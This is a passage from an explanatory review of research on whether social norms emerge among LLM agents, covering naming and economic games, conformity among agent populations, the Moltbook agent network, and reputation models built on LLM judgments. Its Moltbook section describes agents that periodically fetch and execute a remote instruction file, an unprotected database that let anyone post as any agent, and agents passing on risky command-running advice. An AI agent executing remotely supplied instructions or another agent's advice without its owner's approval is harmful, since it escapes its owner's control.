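In the naming game, ten of the twelve models usually formed a convention. Six did so after 50 pairings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of those six, and in all five even the first twenty pairings matched, always on the first name in the list. The setup may have produced this immediate agreement, because all the agents read the ten names in the same order and the program counted any unreadable answer as the first name. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled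 list, the five models needed between 75 and 129 pairings, though they still settled on the same name.

The usual comparison is the minimal naming game, in which simple programs collect the names they hear and discard all but one after a match. These programs take a median of 2,076 pairings to reach consensus. With shuffled lists, the language models that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster. The slowest of them, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two runs out of three. The language models' speed mostly reflects the preferences that copies of the same model share.

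Bin Tareaf also describes one run of Qwen3-32B in which 6 committed agents among 24 (25%) overturned a convention after 162 interactions. That share is within the human range of 21 to 25%, but Bin Tareaf chose the run as an illustration because the minority won. Qwen3-32B was one of only two models that tipped at 20%. Five others tipped only at 30% or more, and in two more, no minority tested, up to 40%, overturned the convention. None of the seven estimated tipping points fell within the human range.

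AI agents depart further from human behavior in the other games. In the public goods game, four players each decide how many of their 20 points to put into a pool that gives every player 0.4 points for each point contributed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the first player decides how much to give away, and the other cannot refuse.

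| Game | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | Contribute about half | 8 of 11 close to people |
| Public goods, last round | Contribute about 15% | None of 11 close, and 7 contributed more than at the start |
| Public goods with punishment | Contribute more than without it | 4 of 9 contributed significantly less |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate 20–50% of the time | None of 12 in this range |
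| Ultimatum game | Offer 40% on average | 1 of 12 close |
| Dictator game | Give 28% on average | None of 12 close |

Punishment sustains cooperation in Henrich and Boyd's model, but with four of these language models, letting agents punish one another reduced final contributions by as much as 53% of what an agent could give. The models that spent the most on punishment also tended to have the largest falls, so enforcing a norm could cause a society of such agents to lose it.

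A change to the ultimatum game gives some support to Barrie and Törnberg. People often refuse offers below about a third, even though refusing leaves them with fewer points. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing earned 40 points, which made it profitable to refuse anything less. Only the one model in the set with special training in reasoning used 40 as its threshold. Qwen3-32B, which had shown no threshold under the original rules, now refused 30 points and accepted 33. This matches the human threshold, even though accepting 33 points meant giving up 40, so the model seems to have reproduced a memorized research finding.

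Some models were also sensitive to details that carry no information. Listing the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The human figures are also limited, because they come largely from university students in Europe, North America and Israel.

### From arbitrary names to moral norms

In the naming game, a mismatch penalizes both players equally, neither has a reason to prefer one letter, and an agent will usually give up its first letter after one failure. Moral norms, by contrast, can favor one group, as a rule that daughters must look after ageing parents favors sons. People also hold moral views with more conviction. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie to a dying man won't change her mind because one neighbor disagrees, so moral norms are probably harder to overturn than letters. Blame could make a norm either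 harder or easier to overturn. It deters the first dissenters, but it also silences people who would privately welcome a change, so a norm may have less support than it appears to and collapse once a few people speak up.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) uses simple programs instead of language models and explicitly leaves out sanctions and values. In most settings, committed agents who moved around the network converted everyone, given enough time. The ordinary agents copied the majority around them and had no reason of their own to keep the old convention, so a population with such reasons might never tip.

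The nearest experiment with moral content is by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, including rehabilitative against punitive justice and being for or against immigration. In most of the experiments, 50 agents each start with one of two opinions. The program picks an agent at random, shows it the others' opinions and asks which one it wants to support. There are no points to win, and agents remember nothing. For almost every model and pair, one equation described the chance P that an agent picks the first opinion:

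P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the first opinion's lead, meaning its share minus the second's. The strength of conformity is β, and h is the model's own lean toward the first opinion, which acts like an addition to m. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time when opinion is evenly split, but only 8% of the time when nine in ten support the second. A population that starts with nine in ten supporting the second opinion settles at about 94%, despite its members' lean toward the first. With a lean of 0.4, the same population would move back to the first opinion. As in the conformist towns, the starting shares can decide the outcome, but here only if the lean is weak enough.

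In the experiments, agents running on Gemma 3 27B settled on classifying people by gender self-identification when they started evenly split. When 90% of them started out in favor of classification by biological sex, nearly all runs settled on that instead. Agents on the same model chose renewable energy over fossil fuels whatever the initial split, and agents on Llama 3.1 8B always settled on self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a population could get stuck on the option its agents lean against for more than 60% of the pairs of options with Gemma, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

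De Marzo and colleagues call such outcomes "misaligned" because the population ended up opposite to where it would have gone from an even start, whether or not the opinion is wrong. The experiment leaves out most of what makes an opinion a moral norm. Agents saw short labels without arguments, and nobody acted on the result or blamed anyone. The agents couldn't remember their earlier answers, so they had no commitment to an opinion beyond the model's lean. Still, the result suggests that moral subject matter alone won't stop agents from following a majority.

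*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closer to testing for a norm. It argues that matching behavior could come from imitation or strategy, and that a norm also requires shared expectations about what people ought to do. Twelve agents played a public goods game with 10 tokens per round. After each round, every agent privately stated which contribution was typical and which was socially acceptable. Over 20 rounds the agents came to agree on both, but less closely on what was acceptable. When they could also discuss what to do, the standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for acceptable ones.

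In three of the four models, agents that had given less than they thought acceptable tended to give more in the next round. But asking agents for their views also changed their behavior, because they read their earlier answers before choosing again. The questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens in all four models. Muralidharan and colleagues also tested a mild form of blame, in which agents rated one another and low ratings made it harder to join good groups. Ratings alone hardly changed what low contributors gave next, but discussion had a much larger effect.

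Agents may also be able to develop metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Horiguchi and colleagues found that agents with different degrees of boldness and vengefulness formed metanorms just by talking.

Joining a group that already has a norm seems harder. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes an experiment in which a newcomer agent had to work out a community's hidden, arbitrary norm before it could see the other agents' reasoning in a debate. Models succeeded only when they had an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. They also copied behavior that served no purpose, and kept doing so when it incurred a penalty.

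## Norms among AI agents on a public social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. On the site, which resembles Reddit, agents post in communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people are only supposed to watch. Unlike in a naming game, no experimenter decided which agents would meet or what would earn them points. Several research groups have searched the site's public posts for norms, and they disagree about whether there are any.

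### How an agent takes part

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on somebody's computer and carries out tasks using a language model. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent comes to post. The agent reads an instruction file from Moltbook, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The file contains instructions to fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it. On a typical visit, the agent checks the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next visit. The people who run Moltbook can edit heartbeat.md to change the routine of every agent that follows it.

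Moltbook became famous for posts about machine consciousness and for "crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion. Meta confirmed on March 10 that it was buying the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. The site is still running but has changed a lot. The Brazilian magazine Exame analyzed 24,538 posts in *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, up from 6% in the early phase. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. References to crustafarianism fell from 16.7% of posts to 0.7%, while posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. On October 1, Moltbook claimed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 7.3% had a verified owner. The studies of norms use data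 from the site's first six weeks, so their findings may not hold today.

### Shared formats and complaints about spam

The main evidence for norms comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of over a million posts. The researchers used a program to group similar posts within each of the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts. They then showed a language model the ten most typical posts in each group and asked whether the posts followed a norm specific to that community. The model found at least one clear norm in 130 of the 189.

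However, the prompt defined a norm as a writing format, such as a marketplace where every post gives the item, the price and its condition. Such a format is only a convention unless agents approve of following it or blame others for breaking it. The model also received only the text of the posts, without the writers' identities, so one agent repeating its own template could look like a community with a norm.

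Feng and colleagues tested the model on "mbc-20", a token-trading scheme in which agents post short lines of code in a fixed format. A simple program can recognize these lines exactly, and the model's classifications matched the program's almost perfectly. But machine-readable formats are the easiest to recognize, so the result is little evidence of the model's accuracy on other formats.

The mbc-20 posts also provide the best evidence that agents object to what others do. On February 9 alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the scheme in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the posts' code format). Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had received mbc-20 posts and discussed them.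 They also appeared in 30 of the 60 that discussed the scheme without having received any, which Feng and colleagues interpret as enforcement across communities.

Blaming others for spoiling a shared space is closer to a moral norm than using the same format is. But 305 complaints are few compared with the nearly 600,000 mbc-20 posts in the dataset, and Feng and colleagues don't show that a complaint made any agent stop posting them.

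Feng and colleagues argue that approval changes behavior. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less similar to their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. The researchers attribute this to the reward, but they also found that agents drift away from their descriptions during their first week in any case. The same drop might therefore follow any post picked from the middle of an agent's history, which they didn't check.

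### Warnings about risky instructions

OpenClaw agents can act on their owners' computers, so one agent could do damage by following another's bad advice. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) used 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to study how agents respond to such advice. They labeled a post "action-inducing" if it contained any cue from a list that includes "run", "must" and "steps", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained cautionary wording such as "unsafe" or "risky". Replies to action-inducing posts were more likely to contain such wording than replies to other posts, and Manik and Wang conclude that agents regulate one another selectively.

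They call the difference significant but report no statistical test. Word lists also can't distinguish blame from agreement. Suppose one agent writes "You must never run a stranger's script" and another replies "Right, that's risky". The post counts as action-inducing and the reply as norm enforcement, even though the two agents agree. Posts about running commands probably also attract more talk of security, whatever the agents think of the advice. Even a real warning may not come from a norm the agents developed, because Moltbook's instruction files recommend correcting posts that are wrong.

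### Posts without conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues doubt that the agents on Moltbook interact socially. They collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 91.4% of the threads that received comments, the original poster never commented, and in 85.6% of them, no comment received a reply. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, which suggests automatic responses.

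Agents also rarely responded to agents that had responded to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 cases of one agent responding to another, and the other agent ever responded in return in only 3.3% of them. Feng and colleagues found a similar 2.9%, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found low reciprocity within days of the launch. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other human communities. The Twitter figure isn't a fair comparison, because it counts people who follow each other, which takes only a click.

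Low reciprocity matters for norms because an agent that never returns to a thread won't see that anyone has blamed it. Blame could still work through reputation, as in indirect reciprocity, but Moltbook's reputation scores carry little information. The agent with the highest score had written only four posts. Agents also rarely used the simplest sanction available to them, giving only 1,084 downvotes to 6.7 million comments.

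Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier labeled only 0.01% of the relations between comments and what they reply to as disagreements. Agents may well argue less than people do, but the classifier probably missed most of their disagreements. It was trained on human debates, and Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well it works on text by agents. A separate classifier in the same paper labels 3.1% of posts and comments as toxic, a category that covers insults and harassment. Feng and colleagues asked a language model to flag hostility towards others but ignore mere disagreement, and it still flagged 3.6% of the comments under posts that weren't hostile and 13.7% of those under posts that were.

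### Six changes to the instructions

Most of this evidence describes what agents did without showing why. Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked for causes. They found six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each one, usually over seven days on either side.

| Date (2026) | Change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
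| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | A math puzzle before a post appears, and looser advice on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |
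| About March 1 | A new checklist: reply to activity on your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell by 48%, and comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change behavior at once, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step. For example, a reference file recommended upvoting good posts from early on, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and upvoting increased only after the March checklist made it a step. If this is right, agents on Moltbook get such habits from whoever writes the checklist rather than from each other.

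This explanation fits the way the agents work, but the before-and-after comparisons support it less well than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. Every agent received the new files at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the mbc-20 flood began in the middle of the experiment. The limits on new agents took effect the day before the flood peaked. Afterwards, new agents averaged 3.57 posts, above the supposed limit of 3, and their average number of comments fell from about 29 to about 0.4. The limit of 20 comments can't explain a fall that large, but new accounts that only posted mbc-20 code might.

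Similarly, most of the 83% fall in posts promoting cryptocurrency probably had some cause other than the ban. Their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so the other posts, which the ban didn't cover, must have fallen by about 79%. The ban was also just a sentence in an instruction file, so it is unclear why it should count as a hard limit.

The evidence about soft guidance is thin too. It depends mainly on a four-day measurement in which the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The same checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1% to 12.7% over the same period. So one explicit step had a slight effect and a more prominent one had none, although Zerhoudi and colleagues think the second may need more time. The fall in posting is less impressive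 than it looks, because posting had surged the week before and was still higher after the fall than before February 25.

A better test would give the new checklist to a random half of the agents. Only Moltbook's operators could easily run it.

### What each study counts as a norm

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Feng and colleagues treat a norm as a shared format and public complaints as enforcement. Manik and Wang count cautionary words in replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues look for replies, votes and lasting relationships, through which blame could reach and affect an offender. The complaints that Feng and colleagues found were separate posts, so a count of disagreements between comments and posts would miss them. Agents may well have complained about spam to their own communities while hardly ever confronting the spammers.

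The studies of Moltbook have found both shared rules and blame among agents, but not for the same behavior. Agents in many communities used common formats, but nobody has shown that they scolded anyone for breaking one. They did scold others for spam, but the rule against spam is not specific to any Moltbook community, and people have enforced it on forums for decades. Because the mbc-20 posts have a fixed format, they count as a norm by Feng and colleagues' first measure and as a violation by their second.

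To provide evidence that a norm arose on Moltbook, researchers would need to show that agents in a community with an arbitrary format criticize newcomers who ignore it, and that newcomers comply more often after criticism than without it. Researchers could look for this pattern now, because the public datasets record who posted what and when.

### Other explanations for agreement among agents

Agents on Moltbook can behave alike without having influenced each other. Their models learned from human writing, which surely includes many complaints about spam and warnings about unsafe code, so an agent could produce either on its first visit. That would also explain why communities with no mbc-20 posts complained about such posts. TechRadar reports that the programmer Simon Willison made the same point about the posts on machine consciousness, which he thought replayed science fiction from the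 training data.

Many agents may also run on the same few models, and copies of a model share its preferences, as the naming games showed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology, and they attribute this similarity to the models because it persisted through all six changes to the instructions. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profiles, so it is difficult to test whether agents on different models come to agree.

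According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents also have no lasting memory from one visit to the next. An agent that is scolded on one visit won't know about it on the next unless it rereads the thread, and the checklist didn't include that step until March. This is a serious obstacle to norms that depend on blame, but less of one to shared formats, because an agent that has just read ten posts in one format may well write its own the same way. The feed can serve as the agents' memory while the posts remain visible, which may explain why researchers found many shared formats and little enforcement.

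Some of the posts came from people. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that posts appeared to result from explicit human direction. Four days after the launch, reporters revealed that an unprotected database allowed anyone to post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, found no viral phenomenon that began with a clearly autonomous agent, according to Exame. Exame itself found 651 comments containing what look like leaked instructions or drafts, some of which mention that the user wants a short, genuine comment. An agent's complaint about spam could therefore express its owner's annoyance.

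Manik and Wang's description of Moltbook as having no centralized moderation is also doubtful. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian report based on NBC News, founder Matt Schlicht said in the site's first week that he had handed over most of its operation to his own AI assistant, which welcomed new users and deleted spam. If spam declined after agents complained about it, the complaints may not have caused the decline.

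## A population model with language models as judges of reputation

On Moltbook, nobody could show that blame changed what any agent did. Researchers can follow that effect in a mathematical model, because they decide who judges whom and how a bad reputation affects someone. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. It covers indirect reciprocity, in which people help others partly to keep a good reputation. Without using human participants, they measured how 21 language models judge people who help or refuse to help, then calculated how much people would help each other in the long run if everyone judged by those standards.

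### How the models judge

Each prompt is a short story about two people, such as Liam and Mei. In the story, the model already has a good or bad opinion of Mei, and Liam either helps her or doesn't. The model then has to answer whether its opinion of Liam should be "good" or "bad". Pires and colleagues combined five versions of the story with 16 names from four parts of the world and nine contexts, which range from none to Mei needing money to eat. This produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of Liam's action and Mei's standing. A model's norm is the set of four shares of "good" answers, one for each combination.

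Theorists have concentrated on four norms. Under all four, someone who helps a person in good standing gets a good reputation, and someone who refuses gets a bad one. The norms differ on how to treat people in bad standing.

| Norm | Helping a person in bad standing | Refusing a person in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
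| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

The language models also mostly agreed about conduct towards people in good standing. Nineteen of the 21 always called the helper good, and all but Llama 2 7B, which called nearly everyone good, called the refuser bad at least three quarters of the time. Their answers varied far more when the other person was in bad standing. Here is how often some of the models answered "good".

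| Model | Helps good person | Refuses good person | Helps bad person | Refuses bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to image score, and GPT-4o leans towards simple standing. Gemma 2 27B falls between image score and shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes near stern judging. Grok 2 doesn't follow any of these four norms.

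Pires and colleagues observe that most model families move from image score towards simple standing as the models get newer and larger. But most families contributed only two models, and these often differed in both age and size. Some of the change may also come from greater leniency overall. GPT-4o excused 69% of refusals to help bad people, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also excused more refusals to help good people (20% compared with 3%).

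When the prompt named a concrete need and said what the helper would give up, the models were almost 40% less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad person than when the prompt was vague. Changing the names shifted the average answers by up to almost 10%, and the models judged women who refused men more leniently than men who refused women. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gave no judgment, especially when someone had refused to help, so its norm covers only the cases it judged.

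A one-word verdict may also differ from what a model tells someone in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split a £97 prize with a charity, and it gave the charity everything in all 20 attempts. When it discussed the same decision with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37.

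### From judgments to cooperation

The population model has 100 people who repeatedly play the donation game. In the main calculation, a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5. Some people always help, some never do (defectors), and the rest help only those they consider good (discriminators). Everyone who isn't playing watches and judges the donor by the language model's norm. Attempts to help fail 1% of the time, and people misremember a reputation 1% of the time.

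People sometimes compare themselves with someone else and may copy that person's strategy. The probability of copying is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the other person's lead in average payoff. It is 50% if the two do equally well, 73% if the other is 1 point ahead and 95% if the other is 3 points ahead. In 1% of updates, someone switches to another strategy at random instead, so no strategy disappears for good.

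A population of 100 people with three strategies has 5,151 possible mixes of strategies and keeps moving among them. Pires and colleagues calculate how much time it spends in each. Their cooperation index is the average chance that a donor helps, with each mix weighted by that time. When everyone knows everyone's reputation, the index is about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image score and 0.24 under shunning.

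The differences come largely from what happens to people who punish. By the paper's equations, in a population of only discriminators, 98% would have a good reputation under stern judging or simple standing, but only 34% would under image score or shunning. Under the latter two norms, a discriminator who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, as does the next discriminator who refuses to help him, and so on. Image score still does better than shunning because people can recover their good reputation by helping anyone. Under shunning, whoever meets someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation, whatever they do.

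Stern judging probably beats simple standing because it damages the reputation of people who help everyone when they help a defector. Under simple standing, these people keep their good reputation, so they can become common by chance, and defectors then exploit them.

Most of the language models fall between image score and simple standing, with an index between 0.5 and 0.75. But this comparison assumes that a model always judges conduct towards good people correctly. GPT-4o appears close to simple standing in the comparison, but its full norm sustains little cooperation because it gives a good reputation one time in five to a defector who refuses to help a good person.

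### When people disagree about who is good

So far, reputations have been public, meaning everyone holds the same opinion of each person. With private reputations, everyone relies on their own opinion. People can then disagree even if they all consult the same language model, because each tells it what they already think of the person who needed help.

Suppose that everyone uses Llama 3.3 70B. Anna and Carla correctly remember that Ben is bad, but David thinks he is good. Anna refuses to help Ben. Carla asks the model about a woman who refused to help a bad man, and it labels Anna good with a probability of 83%. David asks about a woman who refused to help a good man, and the probability that it labels her good is 2%. Carla and David now probably disagree about Anna as well. Carla then helps Anna. David thinks Carla has helped a bad person, and the model will label Carla good only 27% of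 the time. Because David misremembered Ben, he probably now thinks that both Anna and Carla are bad. When he refuses to help them, people who think well of them will think less of him.

Under image score, David's mistake would have affected only his opinion of Ben. David and Carla both saw Anna refuse and Carla help, and their opinions of the recipients would have made no difference.

Applying the paper's equations to a population of discriminators shows how much damage such disagreements do.

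| | Llama 3.3 70B, public | Llama 3.3 70B, private | Claude 3.5 Haiku, public | Claude 3.5 Haiku, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone considers a discriminator good | 98% | 53% | 88% | 64% |
| Chance that someone considers a lone defector good | 5% | 40% | 3% | 6% |
| Discriminator's lead over the defector, in points | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

With Llama's norm and private reputations, never helping yields almost as high a payoff as discriminating. Helping everyone yields a slightly higher payoff than either, so unconditional helpers spread, and defectors can then exploit them. Once defectors have taken over, any one person still considers 46% of them good, so anyone who starts discriminating keeps helping people who never help in return. In the full model, cooperation under Llama's norm falls to nearly zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm sustains only moderate cooperation when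 reputations are public, but cooperation falls much less when they are private, because people can still recognize defectors.

Completely private reputations are an extreme case, since people gossip. The model represents gossip as one person adopting another's opinion. If each person does this once on average, the calculated chance that someone considers a discriminator good under Llama's norm rises from 53% to 94%. This result is only for a population of discriminators, but it suggests that the collapse happens only when people gossip very little.

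It could also matter whether people get AI judgments from centralized systems such as chatbots or from models they run locally, a distinction Pires (2025) draws in a plan for a doctoral thesis. A central system that kept one record of everybody's conduct would make reputations public, while separate local models would leave each user with a private opinion, even if every copy were identical.

### Instructions and newer models

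Pires and colleagues also tried to change the norms of four models by adding an instruction to each prompt. The table gives the average change in the share of "good" answers, in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Consider what you would have done in the donor's place | −8 | +6 |
| Consider that your opinion affects others and the goal is to maximize cooperation | +12 | −9 |
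| Consider whether your opinion rewards cooperation and discourages refusal | −14 | −16 |
| Consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as you do | −19 | −10 |

The models differed widely around these averages. When told to consider everyone judging as it did, Llama 3.1 8B called almost everybody bad, including 98% of those who had helped a good person. The instruction about the donor's place made Phi-4 more forgiving of refusals and Llama 3.1 8B harsher towards helpers. Only the instructions to maximize cooperation and to reward it had fairly consistent effects.

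When the prompt gave maximizing cooperation as the goal, all four models moved towards image score. For a model like Phi-4, which starts between image score and simple standing, this shift would reduce cooperation if reputations are public and probably increase it if they are private. A developer who wanted to encourage cooperation would therefore need to know how opinions spread among users before choosing an instruction.

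Newer models don't clearly continue the move towards simple standing. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a game where three players can each pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. Without background information, both models roughly followed the image score norm, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals whatever the other players' reputations.

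Judging is harder in groups, because a player who refuses to contribute in order to punish one bad member also hurts the good one. Wei and colleagues calculated which norms keep cooperation stable in this game. The 128 best norms all require players to contribute when both of the others are good, and require a player in good standing to refuse when exactly one of the others is bad. Under a few of these norms, a population with too many bad reputations never recovers, because players have almost no way to regain a good reputation.

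When Wei and colleagues told the models that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, the models approved of refusals more often, mainly when both of the other players were bad. They still seldom approved when only one was bad. Pires and colleagues found roughly the opposite effect when they mentioned cooperation as the goal. But Wei and colleagues also told the models that refusing can be acceptable in certain situations, so the models may simply have followed that hint.

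### Whether people would judge as the model does

Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same language model about every encounter and fully adopts its opinion. They acknowledge this simplification and suggest giving different groups different AI systems in later population models.

Partial reliance would weaken the effect considerably. Suppose people take Llama 3.3 70B's verdict in one case out of four and judge by image score in the rest. They would then approve of refusing to help a bad person 21% of the time and of helping one 82% of the time. These rates are still much closer to image score than to stern judging, even though Llama's norm is nearly the reverse of image score here.

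Even one case in four may be too many. Maier and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot's advice about a donation highly but gave about as much as people who had received no advice. But that experiment was about people's own giving, whereas the population model depends on people changing how they judge others.

The study also lacks human answers to the same prompts, so it can't show whether AI would make people more or less cooperative than they are now. If people already judge by something close to image score, adopting Llama's norm would increase cooperation where reputations are public. If they judge more like stern judges, adopting almost any other model's norm would reduce it. The calculation does show that replacing one language model with another could change how a population behaves, if people rely on the models.

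The model is also limited because its norm never evolves. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticizes classic models of indirect reciprocity for concentrating on static norms, and the objection applies here too. People in the model copy each other's strategies for helping but never each other's standards of judgment, so a community that suffers under shunning cannot give it up. The model therefore describes what a norm does once everyone holds it, but not whether an AI system's norm would spread among people who hold a different one.

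### AI agents that help or refuse

AI systems might also affect cooperation without anyone adopting their opinions. In two related models, people keep their own norm, but some of those they deal with are AI agents. These agents follow simple strategies that the researchers chose, with no language model involved.

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population with public reputations, where the benefit of receiving help was only twice the cost of giving it. Without AI agents, most people ended up as defectors. Replacing 4 of the 100 members with AI discriminators greatly increased cooperation under image score, simple standing and stern judging. The AI agents made discriminating more profitable, and people could also copy them. When people could not copy the AI agents, the pattern was the same but weaker.

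Defectors exploited AI agents that helped everyone, and cooperation among the people hardly changed. A small share of AI agents that never helped anyone was enough to end any existing cooperation, even when helping was very beneficial.

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, turned to private reputations, where people often mistake justified refusals to help for selfish ones. In their model, each person sometimes deals with a single AI agent, or with one of many copies that share the same opinion of each person. People cannot imitate the AI, and they judge it only by whether it helps, because research suggests that people judge machines by their actions and humans more by their intentions.

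An AI discriminator again increased cooperation. Occasional contact with it was enough under image score and simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation stayed low until contact became frequent, then jumped until almost everyone helped. Under every norm, cooperators' reputations improved relative to defectors', which made it easier to refuse help to defectors rather than cooperators. Greater agreement was not always the cause, since people's opinions of one another diverged more under shunning even as cooperation rose.

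When contact was frequent enough, most people began helping everyone and left it to the AI agent to refuse defectors. The population cooperated more than before, but that cooperation depended on the agent. If somebody switched the agent off, few people would refuse to help defectors.

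## Experiments on people who take moral advice from AI

The population model of reputation assumes that people fully adopt a language model's judgments. Experiments can test how far people adopt them. Researchers give some people moral advice from an AI system, give others different advice or none, and compare the groups' judgments afterwards.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an early experiment, published in 2023 as *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. When they asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes argued for it and sometimes against it. People who read one of these answers tended to agree with it, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and most believed they would have judged the same way without it. The participants only read a short text and gave their judgment straight away. In newer experiments,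 people can argue back, and some researchers question them again weeks later.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which forbids certain acts whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarian principles. In Study 1, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma right after discussing it. The discussions lasted about 2.5 exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas again without a chatbot.

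How often people approve of a harmful act is a poor measure of their principles. Suppose Anna and Ben look at ten dilemmas in which harming someone would do more good than harm, and both approve of the harm in seven. Anna may hate harming people but care even more about how many she can save, while Ben may not mind harming people. Process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, distinguishes the two by adding ten dilemmas in which a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so that both rules and consequences count against it.

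The method assumes that concern for consequences decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, reluctance to do harm leads the person to reject the act with probability D, and otherwise the person accepts it. Let C be the share of harmful acts that someone rejects when rules and consequences agree, and I the share when they conflict. Then

C = U + (1 − U)D and I = (1 − U)D,

which gives U = C − I and D = I/(1 − U).

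Anna and Ben both have an I of 0.3. If Anna rejects nine of the ten pointless harms, her U is 0.6 and her D is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If Ben rejects only four, his U is 0.1 and his D is 0.33. Anna therefore scores higher on both inclinations, although she and Ben gave the same number of answers of each kind in the first ten dilemmas. The formula for D divides by zero when a person's answers are perfectly utilitarian, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such participant from Study 1.

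The table shows the average inclinations in Study 1. The scores appear to be standardized, so 0 is the average over the whole study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Inclination and chatbot | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based inclination, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
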